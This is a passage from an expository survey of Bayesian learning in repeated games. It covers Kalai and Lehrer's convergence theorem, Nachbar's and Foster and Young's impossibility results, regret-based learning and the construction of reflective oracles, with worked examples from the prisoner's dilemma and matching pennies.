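The first result applies Blackwell and Dubins's merging theorem, which shows that d(h), the largest gap between the true and believed probabilities of any event, shrinks to zero. If d(h) is below ε²/3, the true and believed probabilities are ε-close, because the sequences on which their ratio falls outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε are rare enough to leave out of S.

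Kalai and Lehrer get from accurate forecasts to equilibrium through an intermediate concept, subjective equilibrium. It is the subject of their companion paper in the same issue of *Econometrica*, *Subjective Equilibrium in Repeated Games* (1993). In a subjective equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to her own beliefs, and those beliefs predict play correctly. In a subjective η-equilibrium, the predictions only have to be η-close to the truth. *Private-Beliefs Equilibrium*, an earlier discussion paper by Kalai and Lehrer, describes the exact version, in which players may hold false beliefs about others' strategies but never see anything that would change their minds.

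Suppose, in the prisoner's dilemma, that player 1 always defects and is certain that player 2 does too. Player 2 actually defects in the first round and then copies her previous move, and he is certain that she always defects. Both players expect endless defection and observe it. Both also respond optimally to their beliefs, since player 2 defects in every round if she does. This is a subjective equilibrium but not a Nash equilibrium, because player 1 could do better against player 2's actual strategy. With γ = 0.9, she gets a discounted payoff of 1 by always defecting. If she always cooperated, she would get 0 in the first round and 3 in every later round, for a discounted payoff of 2.7.

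Players who meet the theorem's conditions eventually reach a subjective η-equilibrium, for any η > 0, because their forecasts become accurate, as the first result shows, and their strategies remain optimal as they update their beliefs. A player's strategy remains optimal after any history to which she gave positive probability, since otherwise planning to switch strategies there would have raised her expected payoff at the start. Absolute continuity ensures that the histories she actually reaches had positive probability under her beliefs.

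The last step turns a subjective equilibrium into a Nash equilibrium with the same play by changing what players would do after histories that never occur. In the example, we replace player 2's copying with the strategy player 1 attributes to him, always defecting. Neither player's observed behaviour changes, and player 1's belief is now true, so the new pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium.

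The same construction works in general. Players follow their original strategies as long as play remains consistent with them. If player 1 takes an action that her strategy never uses, the others switch to what she believed they would do. Any deviation therefore gives her exactly the payoff she expected, and she had already concluded that no deviation was worthwhile. The others know whose beliefs to use because they all see who deviated. Conflicts between players' beliefs don't matter, because Nash equilibrium only requires that no player can gain by deviating alone.

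Independence matters here when there are three or more players. If player 1 did not deviate because she expected players 2 and 3 to punish deviation by coordinating their random actions, no pair of independent strategies could make that belief true.

Forecasts that are only approximately right create a further complication. Suppose player 1 takes some action with probability 1/1000 and is badly wrong about what would follow. The error barely affects the distribution of play, so her beliefs can still be η-close to the truth. But checking for an equilibrium means calculating what she would get by taking that action for certain, and the error fully affects that payoff. One remedy is to treat very unlikely actions like actions that are never taken, so that the other players respond to them as she believes they would. This changes play only with small probability. Because of discounting, the distant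 future has little effect on payoffs, so only finitely many rounds need this treatment. The result is an ε-Nash equilibrium rather than an exact one.

This proof shows how Bayes-optimal players can reach equilibrium-like behaviour without experimenting. Their actual strategies need not be close to best responses to each other. Player 1, for example, never tries cooperation because she is certain it would fail, so she never discovers that she could nearly triple her payoff. The theorem's conditions still hold, and her play matches an equilibrium exactly.

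### The prisoner's dilemma example

Kalai and Lehrer illustrated the theorem with the class of repeated prisoner's dilemma strategies described earlier. In this class, g_t is the strategy that cooperates for at most t rounds, so g_0 always defects and g_∞ is the grim trigger.

Suppose γ = 0.9 and neither player has defected yet. Player 1 thinks player 2 will defect this round with probability q, and that if he doesn't, he will keep cooperating as long as she does. Her discounted payoffs, assuming she keeps cooperating if both cooperate now, are as follows.

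| | He cooperates this round | He defects this round |
|---|---|---|
| **She cooperates** | 3 | 0.9 |
| **She defects** | 1.4 | 1 |

If she defects against a cooperator, for example, she gets 5 now and 1 in every later round, which comes to 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4. Her expected payoff is 3 − 2.1q if she cooperates and 1.4 − 0.4q if she defects, so cooperating is better if q is below 16/17, or about 0.94. She tolerates this much risk because being exploited only lowers her payoff from 1 to 0 in a single round, while successful cooperation raises it in every later round. With γ = 0.6, she would cooperate only if q were below one half.

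Doubts about later rounds make her more cautious. Suppose she is sure he will cooperate now, thinks he may defect in the next round, and has no doubts about the rounds after that. She cooperates now only if she puts the probability of that defection below about 0.85, because she can defect before he does. If she knows he is playing g_5, her best response is g_4, which defects one round earlier.

Whatever her prior over the class, she only has to decide when to stop cooperating. If she stops after t rounds, her plan produces the same play as g_t, and if she never stops, the same play as g_∞, so she always has a best response inside the class. She also doesn't need to plan for histories that her own strategy prevents, since they don't affect her expected payoff.

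Suppose each player assigns probability b to the grim trigger and divides the remaining 1 − b among g_0, g_1, g_2 and so on, giving each strategy half as much as the one before. A player then expects a payoff of 3 − (21/11)(1 − b) from cooperating forever and 1.4 − 0.2(1 − b) from defecting at once, so cooperating is better if b is above 3/47, or about 0.064. Each round of mutual cooperation raises the posterior probability of the grim trigger and makes cooperating more attractive, so a player who starts cooperating never wants to stop.

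If both players have b = 0.10, they cooperate forever. After ten rounds each gives the grim trigger a probability of about 0.991, and the expected and actual futures are 0.01-close. If both have b = 0.05, they defect from the start. If player 1 has 0.10 and player 2 has 0.05, player 1 loses the first round, and then both defect forever. Player 2 never finds out how long she would have cooperated, but he no longer needs to know this to predict her future moves correctly. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) note in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that, with these strategies, Bayes-optimal players either cooperate forever or end up defecting forever.

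The assumption about beliefs, absolute continuity, can fail even in this small class. Suppose each player gives the grim trigger probability zero and thinks the other has a one per cent chance of starting to defect in each round. Each expects about 2.81 from cooperating and 1.40 from defecting, so both cooperate forever. Each gave this outcome probability zero. However long cooperation lasts, each still sees a one per cent chance of defection in the next round, so their forecasts never merge with the truth. Yet they play as they would in a Nash equilibrium, so absolute continuity is sufficient for equilibrium-like play but not necessary.

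### Which equilibrium, and of which game

Play comes to resemble an equilibrium of the repeated game, which may look nothing like an equilibrium of a single round, as with endless cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. In matching pennies, however, the two coincide. Suppose that in some ε-Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, player 1's chance of showing heads in the next round is one half plus δ. Player 2 could show tails now and toss a fair coin in every later round, for a discounted payoff of 1/2 + (1 − γ)δ. Player 1 can always secure one half by tossing a fair coin. Since the two payoffs add up to 1, δ can be at most 2ε/(1 − γ), because otherwise at least one player could gain more than ε by deviating. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, this allows a chance of heads as high as 0.7, but the range shrinks to one half as ε goes to zero. For very impatient players, the range is narrow even at a fixed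 ε, and Wyeth and colleagues use such players to illustrate convergence to the equilibrium of a single round.

Kalai and Lehrer don't identify which of a game's equilibria the players will approach. In the example above, changing b from 0.05 to 0.10 raised each player's payoff from 1 to 3. The priors determine the outcome, much as the starting probabilities did in Skyrms's account of deliberation, but Kalai and Lehrer's players, unlike Skyrms's, don't need to know each other's starting beliefs.

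The theorem also doesn't identify the priors that meet its condition. Absolute continuity compares a player's beliefs with the true distribution of play, which depends on everyone's beliefs, so one player's prior isn't enough to check the condition. Later authors argued that the condition is very hard to meet when players are uncertain about each other, and a rich class of strategies that meets it appeared only in 2016.

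### Deterministic players and mixed equilibria

A Bayes-optimal player never has to randomise, because she can always take an action with the highest expected payoff, choosing any of them if several tie. But in matching pennies, the players can only approach an equilibrium in which both randomise. It seems odd that they should learn to do this when they have no reason to.

The theorem's conditions could not hold in matching pennies if both players used deterministic strategies. Play would follow a single sequence with true probability 1. Absolute continuity would require each player to give that sequence positive probability from the start, so both would eventually be almost certain of all future moves. Each could secure an expected payoff of one half from then on by tossing a fair coin every round. Since their payoffs add up to 1, each would have to expect about one half. But the player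 due to lose the next round could win it by showing the other side, and then toss a fair coin in every later round. Her expected payoff would be close to 1/2 + (1 − γ)/2, so her original strategy would not have been optimal.

Kalai and Lehrer can't interpret the probability of one half as Aumann does, as one player's uncertainty about a choice the other has already settled, because they compare forecasts with an endless record of play. If the opponent has already settled which side he will play in each round, a player who keeps predicting heads with probability one half never learns to predict him.

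Foster and Young's *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2012) shows how this happens with a natural prior. Suppose each player believes that the other tosses a coin with a fixed but unknown bias, and starts with a uniform prior over all biases. Each then thinks that her own moves have no effect on the other's future behaviour, so however patient she is, she picks the side with the higher expected payoff in that round. If both players show heads whenever they are indifferent, the first ten rounds are HHHTTTTTTT for player 1 and HTTTTTHHHH for player 2. By round four, player 1 has seen one head and two tails, so she predicts heads with probability 2/5 and shows tails. Player 2 has seen three heads, so she predicts heads with probability 4/5, although player 1 is certain to show tails.

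Neither player ever randomizes, but each shows heads about half the time in the long run, so an observer who looked only at these averages might conclude that the players had reached the equilibrium. Each player assigns probability zero to the actual sequence of play, so absolute continuity fails.

The theorem can apply to matching pennies only if the players randomise, and a Bayes-optimal player can randomise only when her beliefs make her exactly indifferent between heads and tails. Foster and Young consider a version of the game with different prizes for different outcomes. In that version, a player who predicts heads with probability 0.127 can randomise only if her payoffs satisfy an equation with exactly 0.127 and 0.873 as its weights. In the original game, a player who cares only about the current round can randomise only if she predicts heads with probability exactly one half.

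Kalai and Lehrer's assumptions allow for this, because a best response may be randomised. When a player is indifferent between heads and tails, tossing a coin and always choosing heads both maximise her expected payoff, but the other player's beliefs may allow for one and not the other. Wyeth and colleagues resolve the puzzle by noting that a class of strategies can satisfy the theorem's condition without containing the deterministic best responses. The players then converge because each uses a randomised best response that the other's prior covers. Bayes-optimality alone gives them no reason to choose it over the deterministic ones.

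## Impossibility results, 1987–2005

Kalai and Lehrer's theorem assumes that no player's beliefs rule out what the others actually do. Between 1987 and 2005, several economists showed that, in games such as matching pennies, players cannot meet this condition simply by having broad priors that cover every strategy the others might plausibly use. If both players have broad priors and can learn to predict the strategies those priors cover, at least one player's best response is a strategy that the other's prior leaves out.

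### Programs that do the opposite

The economist Ken Binmore described an early version of the problem in "Modeling Rational Players" (1987). Nachbar (1996), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, presents it as a one-round game between decision procedures, which we can think of as programs. Each program reads the other's code before choosing an action. A perfectly rational program would give a best response to every rival program. Binmore warned that such a program might be impossible for the same kind of reason that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given program will ever stop.

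Suppose that in matching pennies player 1 has a program M that is meant to predict any rival and show the same side. Player 2 can write a program D that runs M on D's own code and then shows the opposite of whatever M shows, so M always loses to D. Letting M toss coins doesn't help. D can work out how likely M is to show heads and then show the side that M is less likely to choose. Showing that side would win for certain, but M shows it at most half the time. (Reflective oracles later avoided this contradiction by randomising their answers to such programs.)

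David Canning showed in 1992 that in many games the problem disappears if players may use only certain programs. But these sets of programs include a rule for choosing among equilibria, so the players are already partly coordinated.

In a repeated game, players don't know each other's programs, but a similar trick works against their forecasts. Player 1's prior gives a probability of heads for the next round after every history. Suppose player 2 shows heads whenever this probability is at most one half and tails otherwise. Player 1's forecast is then wrong by at least one half in every round. So no prior, however broad, lets a player learn to predict every possible strategy. In 1985, the statistician Philip Dawid had made a similar point about forecasting in general.

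A more modest aim is to predict every deterministic strategy that a program can follow. There are only countably many programs, so player 1 can have a prior that gives positive probability to each of these strategies, and she then learns to predict all of them. But no program can compute her forecasts, even roughly. If one could, a slightly longer program could do the opposite of what she forecasts. Her prior would cover that strategy, so she would have to learn to predict it, which is impossible. Nachbar showed that in games like matching pennies, no program can follow her best response or any strategy sufficiently close to optimal. So if player 2's prior covers only strategies that programs can follow, it excludes player 1's strategy. Leike and colleagues call this typical, since a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than its environment.

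### Nachbar's conditions

Nachbar proved that the conflict doesn't depend on computability. His first theorem appeared in 1997, and *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar 2003, published in 2005) extended it to players who randomise and only approximately maximise their payoffs. He starts with a class of strategies for each player, which we can read as the strategies the other player considers possible. He asks whether any beliefs allow these classes to meet several conditions at once.

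The strategy classes are learnable if, whichever strategies the players use from them, each player's forecasts of the other's next action become accurate along the path of play. Inaccurate forecasts may continue as long as the share of rounds in which they occur shrinks to zero. This condition is weaker than absolute continuity, and a uniform prior over coins of fixed bias satisfies it.

Caution means that a player who considers a strategy possible also allows for trivial variants of it, such as the same strategy with heads and tails swapped. Symmetry means that both players have the same kinds of strategies available. Together they imply the condition that the proof uses. For any deterministic strategy in player 1's class and any rule that translates her actions into player 2's actions, player 2's class must contain a deterministic strategy that plays the translated action in nearly every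 round when the two strategies play each other.

Nachbar treats purity as part of caution. For every randomised strategy in a class, purity requires the class to also contain a deterministic strategy that takes only actions to which the randomised one gives at least some minimum probability. Nachbar argues that the deterministic strategy is simpler, so a prudent player who allows for the randomised strategy should allow for the deterministic one too.

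Consistency means that, for every ε > 0, each player's class contains an ε-best response to her beliefs that remains one after every history she thinks possible. Without the requirement on later histories, discounting would make consistency too easy to satisfy, since a strategy can be nearly optimal at the start of the game and still do badly from round 1,000 on.

Nachbar proved that, in a large set of games, no beliefs make the players' strategy classes both learnable and consistent if the classes also satisfy caution, symmetry and purity. In matching pennies, familiar classes each fail at least one of these conditions.

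| Class for each player | Learnable | Cautious, symmetric and pure | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin only | Yes | No | Yes |
| Always heads, always tails | Yes | Yes | No |
| Coins of any fixed bias | Yes | Yes | No |
| All deterministic strategies a program can follow | Yes | Yes | No |
| All strategies | No | Yes | Yes |

### The argument in matching pennies

For any deterministic strategy s₁ in player 1's class, caution and symmetry imply that player 2's class contains a strategy s₂ that shows the opposite side in nearly every round when played against s₁. Nachbar calls s₂ an "evil twin" of s₁.

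If the players used these two strategies, player 1 would lose almost every round. Because the classes are learnable, she would also learn to predict these losses. She would eventually assign probability at least 0.99 to each of player 2's next 20 moves, and so at least 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82, to losing all 20 rounds. With γ = 0.9, even if she expected to win every round after that, her expected discounted payoff from continuing with s₁ would be at most about 0.28. She could get 0.5 by tossing a fair coin in every round, so s₁ would then be more than 0.2 short of a best response.

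This matters even if player 2 doesn't play s₂, because player 1 thought from the start that this history was possible, and consistency requires her strategy to be nearly optimal after every such history. Since s₁ could be any deterministic strategy in her class, no deterministic strategy in the class meets this requirement.

Randomised strategies fail for a related reason. A player who randomises between two actions and is close to optimal must be nearly indifferent between them, so always choosing one of them would also be close to optimal. If a randomised strategy stays within ε of optimal, then any deterministic strategy that only takes actions to which the randomised one gives a probability above ξ is within ε/((1 − γ)ξ) of optimal. For γ = 0.9 and ξ = 0.4, this is 25ε. Purity guarantees that the class contains such a deterministic strategy, and as shown above, it falls short of optimal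 by more than 0.2. The randomised strategy must therefore fall short by more than 0.008 after some history.

Player 1 still has a best response to her beliefs, but it lies outside her class of strategies. The same argument applies to player 2. In the words of Nachbar's 1997 abstract, each player chooses a strategy that "his opponent was certain would not be played".

In one of Nachbar's examples, each player gives positive probability to three strategies: always heads, always tails and a fair coin. Each prior would contain a grain of truth if both players tossed coins, but tossing a coin is not optimal for either. Once player 1 sees player 2 show heads, she can rule out "always tails", and heads is then the better choice because he may be playing "always heads". One optimal strategy for her is to repeat his first move in every later round. For him, it is optimal to show the opposite of her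 first move in every later round.

If both open with heads, she keeps showing heads while he switches to tails, and she loses every round after the first. His switch has convinced her that he is tossing a fair coin, which makes her indifferent between heads and tails, so she has no reason to change. A similar failure can occur in a game where both players win by matching. If they open with different sides, each copies the other's first move, and they mismatch forever.

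### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem applies to sufficiently impatient players in any game where neither has a weakly dominant action, meaning an action at least as good as every other whatever the opponent does. To cover players of any patience, Nachbar also requires that the payoff a player can guarantee with a fixed action be lower than the payoff she can always get by responding optimally to the opponent's probabilities. In matching pennies, a player who always chooses the same side may never win, but one who knows the opponent's probability of heads can win at least half the time. Rock-paper-scissors, battle of the sexes and many coordination games also meet this condition.

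In these games, using a larger class of strategies does not solve the problem. Nachbar's conditions hold for the class of strategies that remember only the last k rounds, the class that a machine with finite memory can follow, and the class that a computer program can follow. As the class becomes more complex, so does the best response, which stays outside it.

The theorem does not apply to the prisoner's dilemma with impatient players because defecting is dominant. Always defecting is optimal for an impatient player whatever she believes, and any cautious class contains that strategy. The theorem also does not apply to Kalai and Lehrer's example for patient players, in which strategies cooperate for up to t rounds. The further condition fails in the prisoner's dilemma because always defecting guarantees a payoff of 1, and a player cannot get more than that against an opponent who always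 defects. Their class is also not cautious, since it leaves out the strategies formed by swapping "cooperate" and "defect" in its members.

Nachbar claimed that optimisation by cautious players does not guarantee learning, not that learning must fail. The players can succeed if their beliefs exclude the right strategies, but in his view this means that part of the process of reaching an equilibrium takes place before play begins. He also acknowledged that his definitions of caution and symmetry depend only on how complicated strategies are. A prudent player might take payoffs into account as well, and her beliefs might then violate these conditions. He left a theory of how such a player would form beliefs to later work.

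### Uncertain payoffs and exact indifference

In an article that first appeared in 2001, Foster and Young made the players uncertain about each other's payoffs instead of placing such conditions on their beliefs. Their theorem starts with a two-player zero-sum game, such as matching pennies, in which every equilibrium gives positive probability to every action. Before play begins, a small random error is added to each payoff, drawn independently from a continuous distribution on the interval from −λ/2 to λ/2. Both players know this distribution, but each sees only her own payoffs. They then play the resulting game forever.

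If λ is small enough, then for almost every draw of the errors, at least one player never learns to predict the other, with probability 1. Play also fails to come close to a Nash equilibrium. This is true for all priors, all discount factors below 1 and all ways of learning from observed actions, Bayesian or not. The standard for prediction is fairly lenient, requiring only that the average squared error of a player's forecasts, compared with the probabilities the other player actually uses, tends to zero. The abstract of Foster and Young's published article describes the failure as forecasts that are substantially wrong a positive fraction of the time.

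The argument is simplest for players who care only about the current round. Suppose the errors leave player 1 with these payoffs, rounded to two decimals.

| | Player 2: heads | Player 2: tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: heads** | 1.03 | 0.01 |
| **Player 1: tails** | −0.02 | 0.98 |

If she predicts heads with probability q, she is indifferent only when

1.03q + 0.01(1 − q) = −0.02q + 0.98(1 − q),

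which gives q = 97/202, or about 0.48. At any other forecast, she strictly prefers one side and is certain to show it.

Her forecast depends on the history and her initial beliefs, but not on her own payoffs, which give her no information about his. There are 4ⁿ possible histories after n rounds, so she has only countably many possible forecasts over the whole game. For each forecast, the probability of drawing payoffs that make her exactly indifferent is zero, and because there are countably many forecasts, the probability that any of them makes her indifferent is also zero. For example, if she has a uniform prior over coins of fixed bias, all her forecasts are fractions of the form (k + 1)/(n + 2), but the unrounded value of q that makes her indifferent is irrational with probability 1.

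Almost surely, then, neither player ever randomises. If both also predicted each other well, the player about to lose would switch moves, so in every round at least one player's forecast is badly wrong. James Jordan had used the same kind of argument in 1993 to show that players who care only about the current round cannot learn mixed equilibria.

Patient players complicate the proof because they might follow predictable patterns, accepting a loss now in the expectation of gaining later. Foster and Young rule this out by showing that, if both players forecast accurately for long enough, each must expect about half of the total payoff. A player who could foresee the other's next move could do better by winning that round and then tossing coins. Accurate forecasts therefore require both players to randomise for many rounds in a row.

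Indifference is also harder to describe, because a choice now can affect later rounds. Foster and Young compare two plans for player 1, in which she shows either only heads or only tails for m rounds and then plays optimally. If she is willing to randomise throughout those rounds, she must be indifferent between the plans. If both of her payoffs for heads rise by the same amount and m is large, the heads plan gains more, because discounting makes the later rounds count for little. With everything else fixed, at most one size of increase makes the plans equally good, and it has probability zero when payoffs are drawn from a continuous distribution.

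Absolute continuity would make both players' forecasts accurate, so for almost every draw of the errors in these games, it must fail for at least one player. The result extends to some larger games in which only the actions of such a zero-sum game are worth playing. Foster and Young also show that if normally distributed errors perturb the payoffs of any finite game, prediction fails with positive probability, because large errors can turn the game into one of these games. The theorem doesn't apply to matching pennies with known payoffs, where two players who toss fair coins can predict each other's probabilities perfectly.

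### Learning without Bayes' rule

Foster and Young's theorem depends on exact maximisation. In 2003 they dropped both this assumption and Bayes' rule. In their model, each player holds one hypothesis about the others' strategies and plays a slightly randomised, nearly optimal response to it. She occasionally tests the hypothesis against recent play. If it fits poorly, she discards the hypothesis and picks another at random.

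Nachbar calls Foster and Young's model "necessarily non-Bayesian" because a Bayesian cannot throw out her beliefs and start again. Foster and Young showed that in any finite game, with suitable tests and responses, the players' strategies form an ε-equilibrium of the repeated game at least 1 − ε of the time. But the players don't settle down permanently, because a test will occasionally reject a good hypothesis by chance and restart the search.

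Other models replace beliefs about strategies with simpler records of past play. In 1997, Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra studied players who respond optimally in each round to calibrated forecasts. Forecasts are calibrated if, for example, heads comes up in about 30 per cent of the rounds for which the forecast was 0.3. An opponent who does the opposite of what is forecast can prevent any deterministic rule from being calibrated, but a player can avoid this by randomizing her forecasts. Foster and Vohra proved that the frequencies of play approach the set of correlated equilibria, which are the equilibria a mediator can produce by making private suggestions to the players. Nachbar notes that players who use such forecasts aren't Bayesian in the standard sense, so his theorem doesn't cover them.

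Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell reached the same destination in 2000 without any forecasts. Their players use regret, the amount by which a player's average payoff would have been higher if she had replaced one action with another throughout the past. Let p(j, k) be the share of past rounds in which player 1 did j and player 2 did k. Player 1's regret for not having done j′ whenever she did j is

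Σₖ p(j, k) · [u(j′, k) − u(j, k)].

She switches from her last action j to each alternative j′ with a probability proportional to this regret when it is positive, and otherwise repeats j. If everyone follows this rule, all positive regrets shrink to zero, so in the limit the frequencies p(j, k) satisfy Aumann's inequality for a correlated equilibrium.

This kind of learning needs no prior, and players don't have to know each other's payoffs. But it only guarantees convergence of long-run frequencies, and only to the correlated equilibria of the one-shot game. In matching pennies, each of the four outcomes occurs about a quarter of the time in the long run, though play in any particular round may be far from equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, the share of rounds with mutual defection tends to 1. The players ignore how their actions affect the others' future behaviour, so they can't sustain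 the cooperation that Kalai and Lehrer's patient players can.

### Later defences of Bayesian learning

Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, keeps Bayes' rule and nearly optimal play but weakens Nachbar's learnability condition. Norman requires accurate forecasts only for the play that results when both players respond nearly optimally to their beliefs, not for every pair of strategies in the two classes, as Nachbar does.

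This matters in coordination games. Suppose both players win if they show the same side of a coin. The evil twin of "always heads" is then "always tails", which makes both players lose every round. If they predicted this outcome and cared about their payoffs, at least one of them would change sides. The players therefore don't need beliefs that would let them learn to predict endless mismatches, and Nachbar's contradiction doesn't arise.

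Norman proves that play eventually resembles an ε-Nash equilibrium if the class contains nearly optimal responses and the players learn to predict the play those responses produce. He applies this to coordination games in which each player believes that the other's strategy depends only on the last κ rounds. If κ is large enough and each player starts with a uniform prior over these strategies, both requirements hold. The proof requires the players to know the limit on memory, because without a known limit, two strategies that look alike so far could differ without bound in the future.

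The defence does not extend to matching pennies, where player 2 wins every round by playing as player 1's evil twin. Norman calls such an opponent an "evil genius" because he hurts the other player while maximising his own payoff. The conflict between prediction and optimisation therefore remains for sufficiently impatient players. It also remains for players of any patience if every nearly optimal strategy in the class gives positive probability to every action after every history.

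Norman also describes work by Yuichi Noguchi that recasts Foster and Young's hypothesis testing as Bayesian updating. Noguchi constructs priors that incorporate the search and testing, so a player who updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule behaves much like one who discards failed hypotheses. With these priors, play converges to an approximate Nash equilibrium in a weak sense, even in versions of matching pennies with perturbed payoffs. However, the players' responses are smooth and only nearly optimal, and the result requires a condition on how complex their behaviour can be.

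## Reflective oracles and one-shot games, 2015

Two programs that try to predict each other by simulation never finish, however much computing power they have. A halting oracle is an imaginary device that solves the halting problem for ordinary programs. A player who has one can predict an opponent who is an ordinary program, but in general she cannot predict an opponent who has one too.

In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) proposed a different device, the reflective oracle. They objected that game theory describes players separately from everything else in a game, although real players are physical objects, like rocks and clouds. They wanted an agent that could treat its opponents as an ordinary part of its environment and still predict that environment when it contained agents as capable as itself.

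### What the oracle answers

The programs in this model can toss coins with any rational probability of heads and can query an oracle O. A program queries O with a program M and a rational number p between 0 and 1 to find out, roughly, whether M returns 1 with probability greater than p. M may also query O. If M is certain to stop and return 0 or 1, a reflective oracle must answer as follows.

| True probability that M returns 1 | Oracle's answer to (M, p) |
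|---|---|
| Above p | 1, with certainty |
| Below p | 0, with certainty |
| Exactly p | 0 or 1, at random with any probabilities |

If M returns 1 with probability 0.7, for example, the oracle must answer 1 for p = 0.5 and 0 for p = 0.9, and may answer either way for p = 0.7. Its answers are independent across calls, even when a program repeats a query. A table that gives the probability of the answer 1 for every query therefore describes an oracle completely.

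A program can use the oracle to estimate the output probability of another program, M, by repeated halving. It asks about 0.5, then about 0.25 or 0.75, and so on. Ten queries narrow the probability to an interval of length 1/1024. Wyeth and colleagues point out that this search needs only M's description. It never runs M, so it can't get stuck in an endless simulation. But no number of queries can establish that the probability is exactly 0.7, and this limit keeps the oracle consistent.

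### A program that defies the oracle

Suppose a program L asks the oracle whether L itself returns 1 with probability greater than one half, then returns the opposite of the answer. (A standard theorem of computability theory shows that a program can refer to its own code.) An oracle that always gave definite answers would be wrong about L whatever it answered.

A reflective oracle can answer at random. Let x be the probability that it answers 1, so that L returns 1 with probability 1 − x. If 1 − x were above one half, the oracle would have to answer 1 with certainty, so x would be 1 and L would never return 1. If 1 − x were below one half, x would have to be 0, and L would always return 1. Both cases are contradictory, so x is one half. L then returns 1 with probability one half, which is exactly the threshold, where any answer from the oracle is allowed. Leike and colleagues note that every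 reflective oracle must answer this way about L.

The oracle's probability of returning 1 depends on the threshold in L's query. If the threshold is 0.3 instead, the same reasoning gives 1 − x = 0.3, so the oracle has to return 1 with probability 0.7.

Other programs allow the oracle more than one consistent answer. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program itself will return 1 with probability greater than one half, then returns the oracle's answer. The oracle can answer 1 with probability 0, one half or 1, each of which is consistent with what the program then does. There is therefore more than one reflective oracle, and the definition does not single one out.

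### Programs that may never stop

Fallenstein and colleagues extend the definition to cover programs that never halt. Excluding them would be awkward, because no general method can tell whether a program will halt. The oracle must answer 1 if M returns 1 with probability above p, and 0 if M returns 0 with probability above 1 − p.

Suppose M returns 1 with probability 0.3, returns 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle must answer 1 for thresholds below 0.3 and 0 for thresholds above 0.5. Leike and colleagues let it answer anything in between, separately for each threshold. Wyeth and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which each program has a single cutoff and the oracle always answers 1 below it and 0 above it. If the cutoff for M is 0.45, the oracle answers as if M returned 1 with probability 0.45 and 0 with probability 0.55, which divides the missing 0.2 between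 the two outputs. The stricter definition also works for programs with more than two outputs, as long as the cutoffs for the outputs add up to 1.

For a program that never stops, the cutoff can be anywhere from 0 to 1, so reflective oracles can differ a great deal. Wyeth and colleagues show that any probability distribution over sequences can be computed with the help of some reflective oracle. No single oracle works for all distributions, because there are only countably many programs to compute them.

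### Why such oracles exist

The definition is circular because the correct answers depend on what programs do, which in turn depends on the answers. To prove that some oracle satisfies the definition, Fallenstein and colleagues start with two tables of guesses. The first gives the probability that the oracle answers 1 to each query. The second gives, for each program at each possible stage of its calculation, the probability that it will return 1.

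A correction rule then checks the tables against each other. The new entry for the query (M, p) is 1 if the table of programs gives M a probability above p, and 0 if it gives M a probability below p. If the probability is exactly p, any entry from 0 to 1 will do. To correct the entry for a program, the rule looks one step ahead:

- If the program tosses a coin, its new entry is the average of the entries for the two states that may follow, weighted by the coin's probabilities.
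- If it calls the oracle, the weights come from the table of queries.
- If it stops, the entry is 1 or 0, according to what it returns.

A pair of tables is a fixed point if the rule allows it to stay as it is. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which Ky Fan extended to infinitely many dimensions in 1952, guarantees that such a pair exists. Game theorists often use the theorem to prove that games have Nash equilibria. It requires, among other things, that the corrections allowed for any pair of tables form a convex set, meaning that every average of two allowed corrections is also allowed. Convexity requires randomised answers here. If the rule allowed only 0 and 1 at exact equality, their average would not be allowed, and the program L would have no fixed point.

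At a fixed point, the entry for M is at least the probability that M returns 1 and at most the probability that it doesn't return 0. Fallenstein and colleagues prove this by induction on the number of steps M takes. If M is certain to return 0 or 1, the two bounds are equal and the entry is the probability that M returns 1. If M may run forever, the entry is the cutoff.

The theorem does not show how to find the fixed point, and repeating the correction may not reach it. For example, if the first guess is that L returns 1 with probability 0.7, the answer is 1, which makes L return 0. The next answer is then 0, which makes L return 1, and the cycle repeats.

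Fallenstein and colleagues give a second proof, which provides a method for finding the oracle's answers to a finite set of queries. The programs in these queries may ask the oracle only about queries in the same set, and only a bounded number of times. The oracle's answers are then the equilibrium strategies of an ordinary game.

The game for L has three players, who each choose 0 or 1. The main player's probability of choosing 1 represents the oracle's probability of answering 1. His payoff for choosing 0 is one half. His payoff for choosing 1 is whatever L would return if the oracle's answer were the choice of the second player, the copy. Without the copy, the main player's own choice of 1 would determine what L returned.

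The third player ensures that, in equilibrium, the copy chooses 1 exactly as often as the main player does. The third player wins by choosing 0 when the copy chooses 1 and the main player chooses 0, or by choosing 1 when the copy chooses 0 and the main player chooses 1. The copy wants to match the third player. If the copy chose 1 more often than the main player, the third player would do best with 0, and the copy would then prefer 0 as well. The main player is indifferent only if the copy chooses 1 half the time. In general, n queries with at most B oracle calls each require n(2B + 1) players, and any algorithm that computes Nash equilibria will find the oracle's answers.

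### Approximating the whole oracle

Leike and colleagues found a procedure in 2016 that covers all queries. It numbers the queries and searches for better and better approximations to a reflective oracle. An approximation at stage k gives each of the first k queries a probability that is a multiple of 2^(−k). To check the approximation, the procedure runs each program in those queries for k steps. If a program needs more time or makes a query further down the list, the procedure counts it as not having stopped, and it makes a similar allowance for rounding. An approximation passes if it does not violate the definition of a reflective oracle. The procedure then looks for an approximation at stage k + 1 that agrees with the current one up to rounding. If there is none, it goes back and tries a different approximation.

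The search never runs out of candidates, because rounding the answers of a true reflective oracle gives an endless chain of approximations that pass every check. Each stage has only finitely many candidates, so the search can return to it only finitely often. The approximations therefore settle on a single chain, and the limit of that chain is a reflective oracle. This oracle is limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce approximations that converge to it but gives no bound on their error.

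No program can compute a reflective oracle's answers to a known precision. If one could, a second program could use it to estimate, to within 1/3, the probability that the oracle answers 1 when asked whether the second program is more likely to return 1 than 0. The second program could then return 0 if the estimate was above one half, and 1 otherwise. Since this program never tosses a coin, the oracle would have to answer with certainty, and that answer would be wrong. Leike and colleagues use a similar argument to show that reflective oracles don't in general solve the halting problem. With a solution to that problem, a program could compute the limit of the search and return the opposite in the same way.

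### Choosing an action with one query

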